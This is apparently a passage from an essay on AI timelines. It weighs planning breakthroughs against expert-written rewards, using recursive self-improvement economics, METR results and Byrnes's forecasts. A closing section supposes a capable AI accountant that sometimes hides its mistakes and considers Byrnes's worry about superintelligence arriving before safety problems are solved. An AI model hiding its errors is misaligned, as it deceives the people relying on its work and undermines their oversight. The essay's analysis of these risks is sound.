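Gains from training on expert-built tasks can transfer too. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 such tasks, and the model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On a benchmark of software projects that take hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. But this was transfer from one kind of programming to another, so it provides little evidence about transfer to law or management.

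A better test would leave out whole professions. Researchers could train one model on checkable tasks from 5 fields, another on 20 and another on 80, with the same total amount of training. Experts from professions outside all three sets would judge, blind, the models' work in those professions. If the scores rose steadily with the number of fields, that would support Barnett and colleagues. If they stayed flat, but training on a few hundred expert-written tasks from an omitted profession produced a large improvement, companies would probably have to keep hiring experts for each field.

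### What maps of brain wiring could show

None of these experiments can show whether people learn quickly because of their inborn rewards. Marblestone wants to investigate that with connectomes, which map a brain's neurons and their connections. He told Patel that he would like to map an entire mouse brain, the human steering subsystem and the whole brains of several mammals with different social instincts.

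If his view is right, these mammals should differ a lot in their steering subsystems but have similar wiring in the cortex. His view would be weakened if the steering subsystems were nearly identical and the cortex had new kinds of connection in the more capable species. The maps could also show how many separate reward and training signals there are and which regions receive them. The closest existing evidence is the cell-type atlases, which show where the brain is most varied but not how its cells connect.

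E11 Bio, a research organisation supported by Marblestone's Convergent Research, is trying to cut the cost of a mouse connectome from an estimated several billion dollars to the low tens of millions. Its method uses light microscopes, which also let researchers identify the molecules at each connection. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, so mapping all of it would still cost billions. Marblestone thinks a focused programme could make significant progress for hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

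Patel objected that researchers can see every weight in an artificial network and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that he wants to know the brain's architecture, learning rules and training signals, and that a map would rule out many current theories about them. He doesn't need to know what each circuit has learned. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki doubts that terms borrowed from AI describe what the brain does. If he is right, researchers might look for reward functions in the map and misread what they find.

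Even a complete map wouldn't show how strong each connection is, or how much a particular reward contributes to learning. Researchers would need experiments on living animals to measure these. They could switch off the drive to seek company in young mice and measure what the mice fail to learn. If the mice learned everything except social behaviour at the normal speed, that drive probably contributes little to learning in general, at least in mice.

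## What each answer implies for timelines

People who disagree about planning and rewards should also disagree about which evidence a forecaster ought to look at.

### If planning needs a discovery

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that language models will fall short of superintelligence whatever companies add to them, and that a more brain-like algorithm will replace them. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that it will take "probably 5 to 25 years", which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050.

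He defends the early end by pointing out that it took only five years to go from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. During that time, companies also had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of specialists, and he thinks a new algorithm would require neither. For the late end, he mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that has gone unproved for years despite a $1 million prize. A proof might be short and elegant but still take a long time to find, and the same could be true of the missing algorithm.

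Someone who shares his low opinion of language models could easily expect advanced AI to take longer. The success of these models is the main reason many people have short timelines, so if the models stall, most of the evidence for short timelines disappears. Neuroscience also hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, despite being a fairly old field.

The timeline depends heavily on the size of the missing discovery. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point with a list of landmarks that includes the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024). AGI will probably still use neural networks and deep learning. A discovery about as big as the step from chatbots to reasoning models might take two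 years, while one closer to the step from the perceptron to deep learning might take 43.

Marblestone told Patel in December 2025 that his timelines were "more in the 10-year-ish range", though he didn't hold the view strongly. Language models seem to him oddly different from brains, and he is waiting for something more brain-like. This reason has little to do with rewards. He doesn't claim that language models can't lead to advanced AI, but he would have been more confident that the field was on the right path if systems like AlphaZero had produced the abilities of GPT-5.

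Byrnes expects progress after the discovery to be broad and fast. It would be broad because one algorithm could learn any job, just as one kind of brain can learn accounting or surgery, so nobody would have to prepare separate training for each profession. It would be fast because he thinks getting from the first clearly impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. He says the AI 2027 scenario has this step taking millions of person-years.

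A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks progress that fast is unlikely, because early versions of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient and developers would combine them with language models to get useful results sooner. The commenter estimates that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play took roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power.

How long such an increase would take depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. If the first human-level system needs the world's biggest cluster, a further 30- to 300-fold increase would take roughly two to four years at that rate, or less if the algorithm also improves. But Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take about one consumer graphics card, in which case a company could get 300 times as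 much computing power in an afternoon.

The prediction of broad progress follows fairly directly from the idea of a general learning algorithm, but the predicted speed depends on a guess about computing power that nobody can check yet.

### If experts have to write the rewards

If progress depends on expert-written rewards, their cost should be possible to estimate. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in a year would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the usual prices, ignoring the cost of the simulated software. Multiplying the number of tasks by Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task gives the cost of training on them. The last column divides the tasks equally among 800 occupations.

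| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing to train on them | Tasks per occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion | 6,250 |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | 625 |

The computing needed to train on the cheap tasks costs 12 times as much as the tasks themselves, but the largest AI companies could still consider spending these sums. If 6,250 good tasks were enough to teach a model an occupation, money alone wouldn't keep these companies from covering every occupation in the economy within a few years. But nobody has shown that 6,250 would be enough, and long projects would probably need far more expensive tasks.

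Quality could be a tighter limit. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's earnings were limited only by how many tasks it could produce at the quality its customers required. Suppose a good reviewer can check four tasks a day, or about 1,000 a year. Checking five million tasks in a year would then take 5,000 reviewers. At $200,000 each, they would cost another $1 billion. A large company could pay that, but it would have more trouble finding 5,000 people who know a profession well and can also spot the ways a model might cheat.

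Skipping the checks would be expensive too. If 30% of the five million tasks were broken, about the share OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro, the company would spend $3.6 billion on computing that trains its model with bad rewards.

The pace also depends on how much of the work companies can do at once. Suppose a team needs a year to prepare good tasks for one occupation. Forty teams would take 20 years to cover 800 occupations, and 400 teams would take two years. Expert-written rewards therefore don't necessarily imply long timelines, but they do imply that models would learn some tasks earlier than others. Models would probably learn to file expense reports long before they could run a law firm. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that AI laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to measure, and expected rapid growth in training for office tasks.

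### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that companies' spending on training models to use office software is evidence against short timelines. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, there's no point in training them beforehand on every piece of software. He thinks the spending therefore suggests that they won't, and that AGI isn't near.

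The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares expert-made training data to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into code. He moved slightly towards longer timelines because he thinks a real AGI shouldn't need so much help from experts.

Patel's best example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told the biologist it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel doesn't dispute that, but the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and tomorrow she will have a different small task. If each task needed $20,000 of custom training, automating 100 of them would cost one laboratory $2 million, whereas a new colleague could learn them from a few conversations.

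The weak point in the dilemma is the word "soon". Suppose a company spends $10 million on accounting tasks and the improved model earns it an extra $1 million a month. It gets its money back in ten months, even if a model that learns on the job makes the tasks worthless after a year. Spending like this is therefore good evidence that companies don't expect such a model within months. It's much weaker evidence about whether they expect one within five years, and companies can be wrong about their own technology.

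The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that expert-built training will produce a general learner. Each new skill might take less training than the one before, until a model can pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples. The earlier training would then have been useful because it removed the need for more. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize expect something like this. Experiments give them some support, since training in one area often improves performance in others, but the gains are uneven and mostly come from short tasks.

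Others reply to Millidge that companies may not need a general learner, because they can find a valuable skill that models lack, build training for it, include it in the next training run and repeat the process. A company that kept doing this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if its models learned far less efficiently than people. Patel would reply that a job isn't a fixed list of skills. People do many tasks each day that depend on judgement and on what they have learned at that workplace, and those tasks change from day to day.

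He accepts that it's more efficient to train a model once to use a web browser, so that every copy can do it, than to have each copy learn separately. He doesn't think this works for knowledge that only one company needs.

Some people with short timelines tell Patel that companies only have to automate AI research, and the automated researchers can then work out how to make AI learn on the job. Patel finds this very implausible, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. But people can invent things with abilities they lack themselves, as they did with aircraft. The question is whether models can do good research despite learning poorly from experience, which researchers can measure.

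Patel also argues that companies wouldn't teach models to make consultants' slides if they expected to automate AI research soon. This isn't very convincing, since selling a model that makes good slides is one way to pay for the research.

His own timelines aren't especially long. He expects AGI, which he suggests defining as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, "in the next decade or two". He thinks that in 2026 AI companies might release something they call continual learning (learning that continues after training), but that human-level continual learning could take another 5 to 10 years. He expects gradual improvement, with competitors quickly copying each advance.

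Patel thinks AI lacks an ability to learn and remember that is separate from planning and reward design. Suppose a manager tells an AI accountant on Monday that the company deducts refunds in the month of the return. The accountant now knows what counts as success and can easily plan the next report, but it could still forget the rule by Friday. Written notes help with a rule this simple, but they help less with skills that build up over months, such as knowing which figures from the southern office to distrust. If Patel is right, planning and reward design could both improve without producing AGI.

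### If models can write the rewards

Experts would limit progress much less if models wrote most of the rewards. Suppose an expert now spends eight hours writing a task and two hours checking it. Once a model writes the draft, the expert only has to check it and can produce five times as many tasks. After that, output grows only if models also take over some of the checking.

In the experiment with evolving rubrics, models already came close to doing both, although the researchers still needed doctors' criteria to check whether the method worked. If this continues, each generation of models could prepare better training for the next. This would be one example of a wider feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

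Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified form, it requires

r × p × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing a given level of capability requires, has roughly tripled each year, and so has total research effort, so r is about 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is c, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The estimate for c is about 6.5, which means that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6 points. The proportional increase in research productivity from one more point of capability is p. For the product of r, c and p to exceed 1, p must be greater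 than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Their rough estimate of p since the launch of coding agents is 9%. A 10% gain in efficiency therefore makes research only about 6% more productive. Because r is 1, research effort has to grow by 10% to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. AI supplies a little over half of that increase, and progress would slow down unless companies provided the rest by adding researchers and chips.

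This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when the whole training process is counted. Using that figure and keeping the others the same raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold for p to about 7%, so a p of 9% would already be enough. They also say that p has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

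Direct evidence about AI's contribution to research is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift at the company from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of about four times from Anthropic. They warn that such figures are hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

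METR found much smaller effects when agents worked alone. The Decoder reports that METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough at that rate to pay people for an improvement of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions.

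The reward in this contest is the training time, which a clock can measure, so a badly written reward probably isn't to blame. Choosing promising experiments seems to be the harder part. But the agents also started from a version that people had already improved many times. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples, and they mention several researchers who think that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. People may have already found most of the easy improvements before METR's agents started.

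Rewards could still determine which parts of research speed up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, than where each test takes many, such as designing a new architecture. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing. If AI makes one 10 times as efficient, the total computing falls to 55% of the original. At 100 times, it falls only to 50.5%. Progress would then nearly stop until somebody improved the other process.

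The acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and AI research, which have many automatic checks, but more slowly at other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues don't model reward design separately, but it falls partly under data, which they list as a possible bottleneck. If the scarce data is expert-written tasks, faster AI research would improve AI at legal and medical work only to the extent that it made those tasks easier to write or reduced the number that models need.

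### Forecasts that combine every obstacle

Most published forecasts don't separate planning from rewards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR estimated that length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings longer, so AI would reach it in late 2028 if that rate held.

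That calculation assumes the trend continues and that a 50% success rate is good enough. It is also based mostly on software tasks, where programs can check much of the work. If reward design is the main obstacle in other kinds of work, models might complete year-long software projects by 2028 and still be unable to manage an office.

A forecast's date also depends on the forecaster's definition of AGI and assumptions. Suppose a forecaster defines AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. She gives an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100 and, assuming that it does, a median date of 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 40%, half of 80%, rather than the 50% that the median alone suggests.

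If experts have to write rewards one field at a time, the word "every" in this definition means that a single profession with poor rewards could delay AGI by years, even if AI had taken over all the others. Patel's 95% threshold would allow 40 of 800 equally large occupations to lag behind. If planning needs a single discovery that then works everywhere, AI would meet both definitions at almost the same time.

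A doubling time or a median date also can't show how much delay a forecaster expects from reward design. Two forecasters might both answer 2040, one because she expects a discovery in planning around then and the other because he expects experts to need that long to design the rewards. After a breakthrough in planning, only the first should move her date much earlier.

### If capable systems come before trustworthy ones

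If a simple reward is enough to make AI capable but not to make it behave as intended, forecasters need to predict two dates. Suppose a model can do all of an accountant's work by 2032 but sometimes hides its mistakes, and nobody learns how to prevent this until 2037. The correct forecast would be 2032 for when AI can do the work and 2037 for when companies can safely hand over their accounts, or later if regulators take time to approve it.

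Whether anyone waits until 2037 depends partly on how many groups could build the system. If it requires an enormous data centre, only a few companies can build it, and governments can find them. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

Byrnes is much more pessimistic because he expects the new algorithm to need so little computing power. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how. A leading group could keep its method secret and use its head start for safety tests, but he expects that to gain months at most.

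He also doubts that people would use earlier versions for long enough to discover the problems. Developers would have little need for revenue because training would be so cheap, and an engineer could gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. So superintelligence might exist before anyone had sold an earlier version. He thinks weaker systems of the same kind couldn't help much with the safety problem either, because by the time they could do useful safety research, inventing superintelligence would be the easier task.

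Someone who accepts this can't treat a long timeline as a reason to postpone work on rewards. The reward would have to be ready before the algorithm looked important, and nobody would know how many years were left. Byrnes says his decisions would be much the same whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away, since people already plan 25 years ahead for retirement.
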